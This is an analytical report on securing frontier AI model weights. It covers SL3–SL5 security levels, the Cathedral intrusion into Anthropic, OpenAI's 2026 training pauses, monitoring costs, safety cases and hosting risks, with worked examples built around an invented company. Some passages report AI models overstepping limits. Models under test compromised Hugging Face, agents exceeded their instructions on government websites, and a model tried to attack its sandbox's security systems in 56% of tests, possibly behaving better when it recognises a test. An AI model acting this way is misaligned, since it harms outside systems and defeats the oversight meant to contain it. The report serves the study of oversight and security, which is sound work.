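The account shows that Anthropic had built a substantial security programme around plausible threats, but not that a criminal group would fail to steal the weights. Anthropic gave no red-team results or estimate of the chance of theft, and wrote that it was not declaring "total assurance". The claim also covered fewer insiders than it would have a month earlier, because Anthropic had just narrowed the standard.

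The internal Safeguards Report may have contained stronger evidence. Anthropic had a good reason to keep some of it secret, since the details of a successful test could help an attacker. But it could have published the number of simulated campaigns, the testers' budget and how far the testers got without revealing their methods.

### Estimates of current security levels

Because so little is published, estimates of where companies stand come from people who work with them. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working out how AI companies could reach SL5, RAND's highest security level. In a talk dated May 30, 2025, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. Thiergart added that nobody had stated this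 publicly.

Thiergart also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. RAND's measures for SL2 rule that out, so at least some companies lacked a basic protection. And an engineer at Google, which Thiergart described as a company most people look to for good security, had taken more than 500 documents on chip design.

Thiergart's estimate is informed, because the task force works with security staff from the leading companies. But it doesn't identify any company's level or give test results that another expert could check. It is also 18 months old, and it covers a wide range, from below SL2 to the beginnings of SL4. Enforcing a security condition that requires SL3 depends on knowing whether a particular company has reached that level, which an estimate for the whole industry can't show.

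### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, Anthropic, one of those companies, had to explain a real intrusion. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, told Anthropic that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Former members of DOGE, the US government's disbanded cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral only months before. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that the agents needed less than 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. They got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from another company.

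Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had first tried for days without success to break into Anthropic's own software. The company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that Cathedral reached some business contacts and basic account records. According to Anthropic, Cathedral did not reach the weights, the AI systems' code or customers' conversations with Claude.

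Cathedral argued that weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the rules of its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws) and had not truthfully disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

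Each company has an interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic needs its customers' trust. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's request. He thought that the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but that outside software is a difficult problem for everyone.

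The intrusion is mainly evidence about the early steps of stealing the weights. Internal messages could help an attacker choose an employee to deceive or bribe. Tarnwick's analysts estimated that a campaign had a 40% chance of stealing a login and a 2% chance of getting the weights by that route. If stolen messages raised the chance of stealing a login to 60%, the chance of getting the weights that way would rise to 3%, and the campaign's overall chance of success would rise from 5.9% to 6.9%. The increase is modest because the attacker still has to reach the right servers and copy the file. It could be much larger if the business systems shared an administrator's account with those servers, but published reports don't establish whether Anthropic's did.

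The intrusion also shows that a developer can include a general kind of attack in its threat model and still be vulnerable to it. Seventeen months earlier, in its 2025 account of ASL-3, Anthropic had listed the exploitation of third-party services as a way to steal its data.

The limit on outgoing data determines whether cutting off access on the same day would be fast enough to protect weights. With Tarnwick's cap of 10 megabits a second, a thief would have only a small part of the file by evening, but at 1 gigabit a second, the thief could have all of it by midday.

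Cathedral's failure to reach the weights is only weak evidence that they are safe. One team failed to break into Anthropic's own software within a few days, but a criminal group in RAND's OC3 class could spend months trying. Anthropic would have learned more from a planned test with an agreed target and a full log, which would also have avoided most of the argument about what Cathedral did.

### Preparing for SL5

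Even a thorough test of today's defences can't show whether a developer could reach SL5 when it needs to. The necessary buildings, chips and vetted staff take years to prepare, so the SL5 Task Force has started with them. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dated March 2026 and updated on June 4, contains 43 controls in ten families. The goal is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of choosing to.

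The task force mainly has in mind a company close to fully automating its AI research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with no outside connections. Smaller "weight enclaves" inside it hold the systems that directly handle the weights. Each enclave must be in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and no windows unless safety codes require them. A company can't easily add all this to an ordinary data centre it has already built.

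Chips take even longer because chip companies need years to develop security features, so AI companies have to ask for these features while the chips are still being designed. The standard calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or physically attacks the hardware. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short because some of their protections depend on a secure area in the computer's main processor, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

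Staffing is also slow. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Their vetting includes interviews with them and their references. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private vetting can ever be good enough against a state, and think companies may need the government's help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering staff, buildings, hardware and software.

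Under these rules, nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code there must first pass tests and carry a digital signature. Staff would have to carry encrypted drives to move more data between enclaves than the limit allows. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and are looking for ways around the problem.

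Because SL5 takes so long to prepare for, outsiders can have unusually clear evidence that a company is far from reaching it. Even if a company promises to reach SL5 within six months, it can't do so if it has no shielded building and has vetted nobody.

Positive evidence is much harder to get. The standard covers only part of what SL5 needs, so a company with all 43 controls would still need many others. The standard also has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that the buildings comply. This is a serious weakness in a defence against the world's most capable states, because the certifier works for the company that wants the certificate. Testing methods are unfinished too. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page for a research training programme, lists red-teaming frameworks for SL5 among the work still to do.

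### Why evidence expires

A test measures a company's security only on the day it is run. Afterwards, engineers change the code, employees leave with knowledge of the defences, and new teams ask for access. Suppose that each week there is a 1% chance that some change opens an unnoticed route to Tarnwick's weights. The chance of at least one such route is then 12% after 13 weeks and 41% after a year. The 1% is invented, but the example suggests that a fast-growing company reviewed once a year could be relying on old evidence for months.

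A red team's failure to break in becomes weaker evidence of security as attackers' tools improve, even if the company changes nothing. About a week before Thiergart's 2025 talk, someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. By October 2026, Cathedral's agents could find a way into a leading AI company within half a day. A red team that failed in early 2025 had weaker tools than an ordinary attacker has now.

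Evidence also ages at different speeds. A shielded wall stays where it is for years, while a list of who can read the weights may be wrong by Friday. A fixed date for renewal is therefore less useful than a list of events that make each piece of evidence out of date:

| Evidence | Events that should prompt a new check |
| --- | --- |
| Inventory of copies and accounts | A new research project, data centre or hosting partner |
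| Vetting and access lists | Someone joins, leaves or changes jobs |
| Break-in test | A major change to the systems, or a new kind of attack tool |
| Threat model | A model with a new dangerous ability, or a theft at another company |
| Building inspection | Construction work or new equipment |

A yearly review is still useful as a backstop, because staff may not notice every event. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, before the first renewal of its ASL-3 approval was due, and the new version relies on risk reports, which outside experts may review. Whatever the schedule, the burden of proof in the 2025 procedure should also apply to old evidence. If Tarnwick rents a new data centre, it can't show that it is still at SL3 until it has checked which copies of the weights are there, and until then it should act as though it isn't.

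## Applying the condition during a training run

The model that a developer has to protect keeps changing during a training run. Tarnwick, the invented company, could start a run with good enough security and fall short two months later, even if its defences stay the same, because the model has learned to do something dangerous. To apply a security condition to training, a developer has to have each level of security in place before the model reaches the ability that requires it.

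### The steps in order

The developer starts by forecasting what the model will be able to do, and when. One way is to train several much smaller models, see how their test scores rise with computation, and extend the trend. Suppose Tarnwick plans a 120-day run at a constant speed and expects the model to pass its virus test, the trigger for SL3, around day 100. Tarnwick's past forecasts of the computation needed have been off by up to a factor of two, so the model might pass as early as day 50.

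Tarnwick then checks when its security will be ready. Its engineers expect to reach SL3 by day 70, a month ahead of the main forecast but 20 days behind the early one. Tarnwick should therefore start the run 20 days later, or plan to stop on day 50 if SL3 isn't ready. A delay is least disruptive before the run starts, because the chips can do other work and there is no dangerous model to guard. Day 70 is also only a planned date, so Tarnwick should leave time for testers to try to break in.

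During the run, Tarnwick periodically evaluates checkpoints with tests that should give a warning well before the model is dangerous. The gap between the warning and the danger is the margin. If SL3 is in place when a warning comes, training continues. If it isn't, Tarnwick stops the run, moves the checkpoints to its best-protected storage, and waits until it has reached SL3.

Anthropic's 2025 policy included a version of most of these steps. Each full round of tests included what the company called an informal forecast of whether more training or better techniques would raise the scores before the next round. The company aimed to finish testing and make a decision within about a month. If a model scored just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow effective compute to grow, but by less than the usual fourfold, until the ASL-3 measures were ready. Anthropic also promised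 exercises to prepare staff for incidents, including a pause in training. These exercises seem sensible, since a company that has never stopped a large run may not know who has the authority to do so until it needs to.

### Section 6.2 of Anthropic's 2025 policy

The most explicit rules for stopping were in section 6.2 of the same policy. They applied when a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't implement them immediately.

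Anthropic would first look for a temporary substitute. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve security measures that gave the same assurance as ASL-3 but were faster or simpler to set up, and they had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's example was storing the weights in a single-purpose, isolated network.

If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights, though it expected to need this rarely, given the temporary measures available. A company that deletes its only copy of a model has to pay to train it again. The equivalent step for a released model was much milder, because Anthropic would withdraw it and could bring it back once it met the deployment standard.

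Anthropic would also pause the pretraining of any other model that became as capable as the one that needed ASL-3. It would treat the two as comparable once the newer model matched the older one's effective compute. Suppose Tarnwick's finished model took 100 units of computation and needs SL3, which Tarnwick doesn't have. A newer model, already in training, uses methods that get 1.5 times as much out of each unit. It matches the finished model's effective compute after about 67 units, and Tarnwick has to stop training it there.

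The temporary measures would not have been enough to restart that run. Under section 6.2, training could resume only after Anthropic had implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard itself and established that it was sufficient for the model. Anthropic could therefore use an isolated network to store a dangerous model temporarily, but not to train another. This strict rule was probably wise, because a network that protects stored weights may be much harder to secure when hundreds of researchers need to train on it.

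The 1x limit was less cautious because, by the time the newer model reaches it, the company has two dangerous models to guard instead of one. At 0.5x, Tarnwick would have stopped the run after about 33 units, when the newer model was still clearly weaker.

Anthropic also planned to enforce the pause by monitoring pretraining, but much of a model's ability now comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. A model that had finished pretraining could go through months of reinforcement learning without any pretraining run reaching 1x. The monitoring described in section 6.2 would not have detected this, though the general promise not to train a comparable model might still have covered it.

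Later in the month this version took effect, Anthropic judged that it had met the ASL-3 standard, so it didn't need these steps for Claude Opus 4. In February 2026, it dropped its general commitment to pause.

### How large a margin

Anthropic at first promised a sixfold margin. It distinguished a red line, where a model becomes dangerous, from a yellow line, where tests give a warning. A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* took the margin to mean that a model should reach the yellow line with at most a sixth of the effective compute it needs to reach the red line.

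The margin between warning and danger has to be larger than the gap between tests, because training continues until the next result arrives. Suppose Tarnwick tests its model each time effective compute grows fourfold, using checkpoints from days 5, 20 and 80, and each round of tests takes 30 days. The day 20 checkpoint shows no warning. Results for the day 80 checkpoint arrive on day 110, when the model has had 5.5 times as much compute as on day 20. If the margin is sixfold, the model can't become dangerous before day 120, so Tarnwick finds out in time. If the margin is only threefold, the model could be dangerous from day 60, and its security could be too weak for the 50 days before the results arrive.

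In general, the margin has to be at least *k* + *d*/*t*, where *k* is the growth in compute between tests, *d* is the number of days the tests take, and *t* is the day of the last clean checkpoint. For a clean checkpoint from day 20, this gives:

| Tests at every | Time to get results | Next results arrive | Margin needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourfold increase | 30 days | Day 110 | 5.5 |
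| Fourfold increase | 10 days | Day 90 | 4.5 |
| Twofold increase | 30 days | Day 70 | 3.5 |
| Twofold increase | 10 days | Day 50 | 2.5 |

If Tarnwick stops training while it waits for results, *d* drops out and the margin needs to cover only the growth between tests.

The main difficulty is showing that a test has the margin the schedule assumes. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, so a model that passed them might have been only a factor of two away from danger rather than a factor of six.

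To design such a test, a developer has to know how scores rise with compute. Suppose Tarnwick's virus score rises by 10 points whenever effective compute doubles, and its biologists think a score of 70% would mean real danger. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, or 26 points, so the warning line should be 44%. But the 70% is a guess, because nobody has yet observed a terrorist using a model with that score. The 10-point estimate comes from smaller models, and the larger one may improve faster.

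*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* makes the second point with an example from research on language models, in which the ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The assessment concludes that a model's risk could conceivably change over an increase of threefold or less, which could make Anthropic's fourfold spacing between tests unsafe. It favors the first version of OpenAI's framework, provided OpenAI could keep to the testing schedule. That version promised tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about it. By 2025, OpenAI relied on forecasts to decide whether to test a model during development.

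Weak testing also uses up the margin. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the company's first review of how well it had followed its own rules. Anthropic had finished one set of tests three days late and replaced some placeholder tests without a clear rule for recording the change. In some tests, it had also left out standard ways of getting better answers, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought all of this posed minimal risk. The three-day delay probably did, but the missing techniques matter more. If they would have added 10 points in Tarnwick's case, a model that scored 40% without them would score 50% with them, which is past the warning line.

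Effective compute also doesn't count gains from fine-tuning and similar methods, which is why Anthropic had a separate six-month trigger for tests. By 2025 the company had stopped using a fixed margin and instead asked whether a model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold. This gives testers more room for judgement but leaves outsiders with nothing to check.

After a model has crossed a red line, the developer could check its safety margin by running the same tests on earlier checkpoints and measuring how much compute separated the first warning from the red line. This wouldn't help with the current run, but the developer could use the measurement instead of a guess to set the margin for the next one.

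### OpenAI's 2026 pause

OpenAI had to stop some of its training in the summer of 2026. Its models had quickly become better at hacking. In February it had released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it was developing a stronger one called Astra.

According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives to warn them about security months before the trouble began. The executives told them that tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that models could come out on time.

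In July, OpenAI was testing its own models when they compromised parts of Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion as it happened. At the time, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and its main reinforcement learning runs, but not every test or training run in which models could use tools. OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, which would mean that customers were using models under tighter controls than OpenAI's own researchers.

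On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests over the previous few days had left it unable to rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet new, stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

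On August 18, OpenAI gave a fuller account. It had stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time:

| Work | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Stopped them immediately after the Hugging Face incident | One workload at a time, as each passed a review or changed its setup |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Halted it for two weeks | At a smaller scale, under stricter controls |
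| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it back for longer | August 28 |
| Astra work that fell short of the new requirements | Paused it from August 7 | As teams moved it to safer systems, starting with safety research |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Still on hold on September 1 |

OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* explains that the pause did not stop all of the company's research, training and products. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic has since described pausing some of its riskier practice environments.

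The cause of the two-week halt isn't entirely clear. In its August 18 account, OpenAI linked the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and Astra. In its September account, it said the halt came after the incident and was meant to strengthen the training systems. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the first halt to July. If that is right, the halt began before OpenAI's finding about Astra, so the finding can explain only the later holds.

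OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On September 1, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. When experts tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

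Part of the evidence for that judgement came from Astra's behaviour. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test, a problem that OpenAI now tries to track during training.

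### The cost of watching a run

OpenAI's new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

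The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computation spent running the model) that it covers, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. Total training compute rises by less, because only part of training is inference. If half of the computation in Tarnwick's reinforcement learning goes into running the model on practice tasks, and monitors cover all of that half, monitoring adds 10% to the total and a 60-day run takes 66 days on the same chips.

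Over a year of continuous training, Tarnwick would lose about 33 days of computing this way, more than twice the length of OpenAI's two-week halt. A company under pressure might therefore find a short, well-publicised pause easier to accept than permanent monitoring. OpenAI's estimate covers only computation, and the company also reported that the new security requirements were very costly and delayed its research.

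A model that can hack can also do a lot in an hour. The monitors would probably have shortened an incident that nobody at OpenAI noticed, but a developer that relies on people to stop a model has to assume that the model can do damage for an hour before they stop it.

### Whether OpenAI followed its framework

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard of protection. Its actions in August look different from this requirement, because some work on Astra continued throughout.

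Whether OpenAI was free to restart its largest run on August 28 depends on when the instruction to halt began to apply. OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability on August 7, but it didn't confirm the finding for another 25 days. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, that doubt alone would have counted as crossing the threshold. OpenAI had no such rule. It had written that models "forecasted to reach" Critical needed extra safeguards during development, but that models that met the threshold had to be halted. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI could restart the run because it hadn't yet announced that Astra was Critical, though a company would then benefit from taking longer to finish its tests.

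Applying the condition also depends on what counts as specifying a standard. By August 18, OpenAI had defined stronger requirements for isolating its research systems and had begun to apply them. It let work continue where those requirements were met and held back the rest. OpenAI could argue that these requirements were the Critical standard, and the framework did not require it to publish the standard before resuming. But OpenAI was still defining and extending the requirements while some Astra training continued, and the framework required the standard to be specified before further development.

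OpenAI probably followed the rule's purpose in part but not its plain wording. It made a real sacrifice by stopping important work when a model's abilities had advanced further than its protections, but it did not halt development of the model.

OpenAI had also expected to avoid this situation, writing in April 2025 that it would update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It had about six months' warning between releasing its first High model in cybersecurity and the finding about Astra. But it still had no published standard for Critical hacking ability when Astra arrived, and on August 18 it was only planning to revise the framework. It had done better with biology, describing the safeguards it was preparing in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold.

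Tarnwick could avoid most of this argument by making three changes to its rule. It should treat a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule that out, list the work that may continue during a halt, and set the standard for resuming before the run starts.

### A pause that was mostly not about theft

OpenAI's stated concerns were containment, alignment and misuse more than theft of weights. On September 1 it said Astra could cause serious harm if people used it for attacks or if it took harmful actions of its own. The list of new controls on August 7 included better protection and encryption of the weights, but only as one item among several. The later accounts are mainly about isolating research systems, monitoring models and training them to behave.

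This makes the episode weaker evidence for a security condition than it first appears. It shows that a leading company can stop a major run for weeks and restart it after changing its systems, but not that a company would stop because criminals or a foreign state could steal the model. OpenAI tied the restart to the safety and security of the training environment, and did not name any class of attacker its weights were now safe from.

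Theft would have been a reasonable concern. By September, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for Sol. But neither those refusals nor OpenAI's monitors would stop a thief from using the model to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, which it can do without human guidance. This ability is useful to almost every attacker on RAND's scale.

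Some of the August changes should make theft harder anyway. OpenAI cut back standing privileges, which give accounts access even when they don't need it, and removed shared services that might have been vulnerable. In Tarnwick's terms, both changes would lower the chance that an intruder with a stolen login reaches the servers that hold the weights. OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell by how much.

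### Safety documentation before training continues

OpenAI paused training again on September 25, within a month of the August restart. The pause covered its latest models and came hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. According to Condon, the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. The incidents dated from the summer, so they don't show that the safeguards it introduced in August had failed.

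Three days later, OpenAI proposed a more regular way of deciding. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning.

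Tarnwick's main claim for continuing from day 20 to day 80 might be that the risk from theft will stay within its tolerance. It would need separate evidence for each supporting claim: that the model won't become dangerous before the next test result, that SL3 protections cover every copy of the weights, and that the last break-in test is still valid. People would be much more likely to notice that the argument depends on an untested margin if it were written out this way than if it were made in a meeting about the schedule.

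OpenAI's guidelines are meant to ensure that someone looks for such gaps. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team has to write a dissenting report with an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Staff must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if they discover something that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

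These rules address a real weakness. The two employees who warned about security had to persuade executives who wanted to keep to a schedule, whereas the author of a dissenting report is entitled to an answer. The automatic pause is better because it doesn't rely on an engineer to decide to stop an expensive run. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and several of them are responsible for research progress. The guidelines make the leader in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to it, which should help a little.

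OpenAI presents all this as early guidance. In September it was still putting the recommendations into practice and working on a framework to formalise them. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI also promises to slow or stop work that would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but the promise is hard to test without a stated limit on acceptable risk.

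The guidelines' largest omission, for use as a security condition, is theft. Their technical part covers training the model to behave, containing it and monitoring it. A developer could do all three and still leave a checkpoint where hundreds of employees can copy it. A fourth part, on protecting the weights, could be added fairly easily. It would list the attackers the developer expects to stop, give the estimated chance that each steals the model before the next review, and describe the latest test of the defences.

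On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company would resume frontier training with stronger defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place in an environment with no internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

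That is much faster than the hour allowed in August, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the order. An offline training environment should also make it harder to steal weights over the internet.

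## Applying the condition to release

When a developer releases a model, it has to copy the weights to many more machines. During training, Tarnwick, the invented company, can keep them at one site of its own. To serve customers around the world, it will probably need several data centres, some of which belong to other companies. Tarnwick could therefore meet the security condition during training and fail it at launch, even if the model's capabilities haven't changed.

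*CloakLM* (2026) describes how, after release, a model's finished weights sit for long periods in the memory of many rented chips that the developer doesn't physically control. Existing protections for these chips cover data as it moves between them, but an attacker who can read a chip's memory can still rebuild the model. CloakLM tries to prevent this by splitting the weights into pieces and shuffling them in memory.

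Release also extends access to the weights to the engineers who keep the service running and the technicians at each data centre. Many teams already have access during development, so Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving it only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it.

After release, anyone can test the model's abilities by using it. Secrecy about unreleased models is already weakening. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so every intelligence agency now knows that Anthropic has something worth stealing.

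### Weights in other companies' data centres

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed where customers could use each of its models. Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka argued that this arrangement probably broke Anthropic's own policy. Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. But if an executive at one of the three hosts ordered such a team to take Claude's weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka didn't think this was likely, and guessed there was a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year.

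Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that ASL-3 protections covered all of the company's cloud deployments. An Anthropic employee also replied that the policy already excluded this threat, because it left out insiders with access to systems that process the weights. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while most readers would expect 50 to 100. The employee then explained that the exclusion was meant to cover only people with authorised access to the weights themselves, but couldn't say why the policy was worded differently. The February 2026 risk report still uses the wording about systems.

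Another commenter defended the hosts. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that none of its staff can access customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. Nitro's design and the review seem like good evidence that Amazon can stop a rogue technician, who is the likelier thief. They are weaker evidence that customers are safe from a host that directs its own engineers to steal from them, and they don't cover the other two clouds.

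Hosting is likely to get harder to check. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* reports that Anthropic has spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, which gives it alternatives if one supplier falls short. But each new supplier is also another place attackers could steal from. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second risk report on rud.is, Anthropic expects more openings for attackers as it adds providers with uneven security.

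### One site compared with six

Suppose Tarnwick has finished the smaller model from the earlier example, which is a quarter as likely as the larger one to cause harm if stolen. Tarnwick can accept a chance of theft by a state of up to 7.2% a year for this model. It could keep the model at one secured site for its own staff, or serve customers from six. The comparison assumes that:

- a state has a 4% chance a year of stealing the weights through Tarnwick's own staff and central systems, however many sites there are
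- it has a further 2% chance at each site that holds a copy, for example through the host's technicians
- the sites are independent, and one stolen copy is enough
- release doesn't change how often states attack, or the criminals' 0.2% chance of theft

With *n* sites, the chance of theft by a state is 1 − 0.96 × 0.98ⁿ.

| Where the weights are | Chance of theft by a state, per year | Within the 7.2% limit? |
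| --- | --- | --- |
| One site | 5.9% | Yes |
| Two sites | 7.8% | No |
| Six sites | 15.0% | No |
| Six sites, one of them with a 10% chance of theft instead of 2% | 21.9% | No |
| Six sites, each with a 0.5% chance of theft | 6.8% | Yes |

One weak host adds about as much risk of theft as four extra ordinary sites. But Tarnwick can serve customers from six sites if it makes each one four times as hard to steal from.

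The assumption of independence probably overstates the risk of six sites. If they all run the same software, an attack that fails at one will tend to fail at the rest, and in the extreme case six sites would be no riskier than one. The assumption about attacks has the opposite effect. If release doubled the number of attempts, the 15.0% would rise to 27.7%.

### Checks to repeat before release

The evidence from the training run covers a different version of the model on different machines, so shortly before release Tarnwick should:

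- test the final version for dangerous abilities with its safeguards removed, because the last rounds of training may have added some
- trace every copy of the weights, including any backups that hosts keep
- compare each hosting site with the chance of theft assumed for it
- remove access from staff who needed it only during development
- hire testers to attack the software that handles customers' requests
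- recalculate the chance of theft with the new number of sites and a fresh estimate of how often attackers will try

The check on hosting sites is probably the easiest to do badly. If Tarnwick assumes a 0.5% chance of theft at each site in its estimate, it needs evidence from all six sites, including how fast data can leave, who has physical access to the machines and how far testers got when they last tried to break in.

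The same check applies to sites that open after launch. There may be several, because contracted computing capacity doesn't always have power and permits yet, as Morningstar points out.

### Options when security falls short

If Tarnwick can't show that its six sites are secure enough, it has several choices. Some address theft of the model, while others address only misuse by customers.

| Option | Effect on theft | Effect on misuse by customers |
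| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use only | Avoids the risk from extra sites, but not the risk at existing ones | Prevents it |
| Release from fewer sites | Reduces it | None |
| Access for selected users | None, unless it also means fewer sites | Reduces it |
| Delay | Avoids the added risk for now | Prevents it for now |
| Deletion | Ends it, if no copy survives anywhere | Ends it |

Restricting access to selected users does not protect a model's weights from theft. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has broader filters, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Their weights are identical, according to rud.is, and the filters are separate from the weights, so someone who stole the weights from a server running Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5. OpenAI similarly planned to release Astra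 broadly while at first limiting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Selected access can also fail without any theft of weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of these was Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, which the contractors could reach for about two weeks. The controls on who could use the model had failed, although nobody took any weights or attacked the controls on copying it.

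The temporary measures in Anthropic's 2025 policy show the same division. If the company fell short of its deployment standard, it could block some answers, switch to a weaker model for certain subjects or make its monitoring more sensitive. These measures can limit misuse by customers, but they would not stop a thief from copying the model file.

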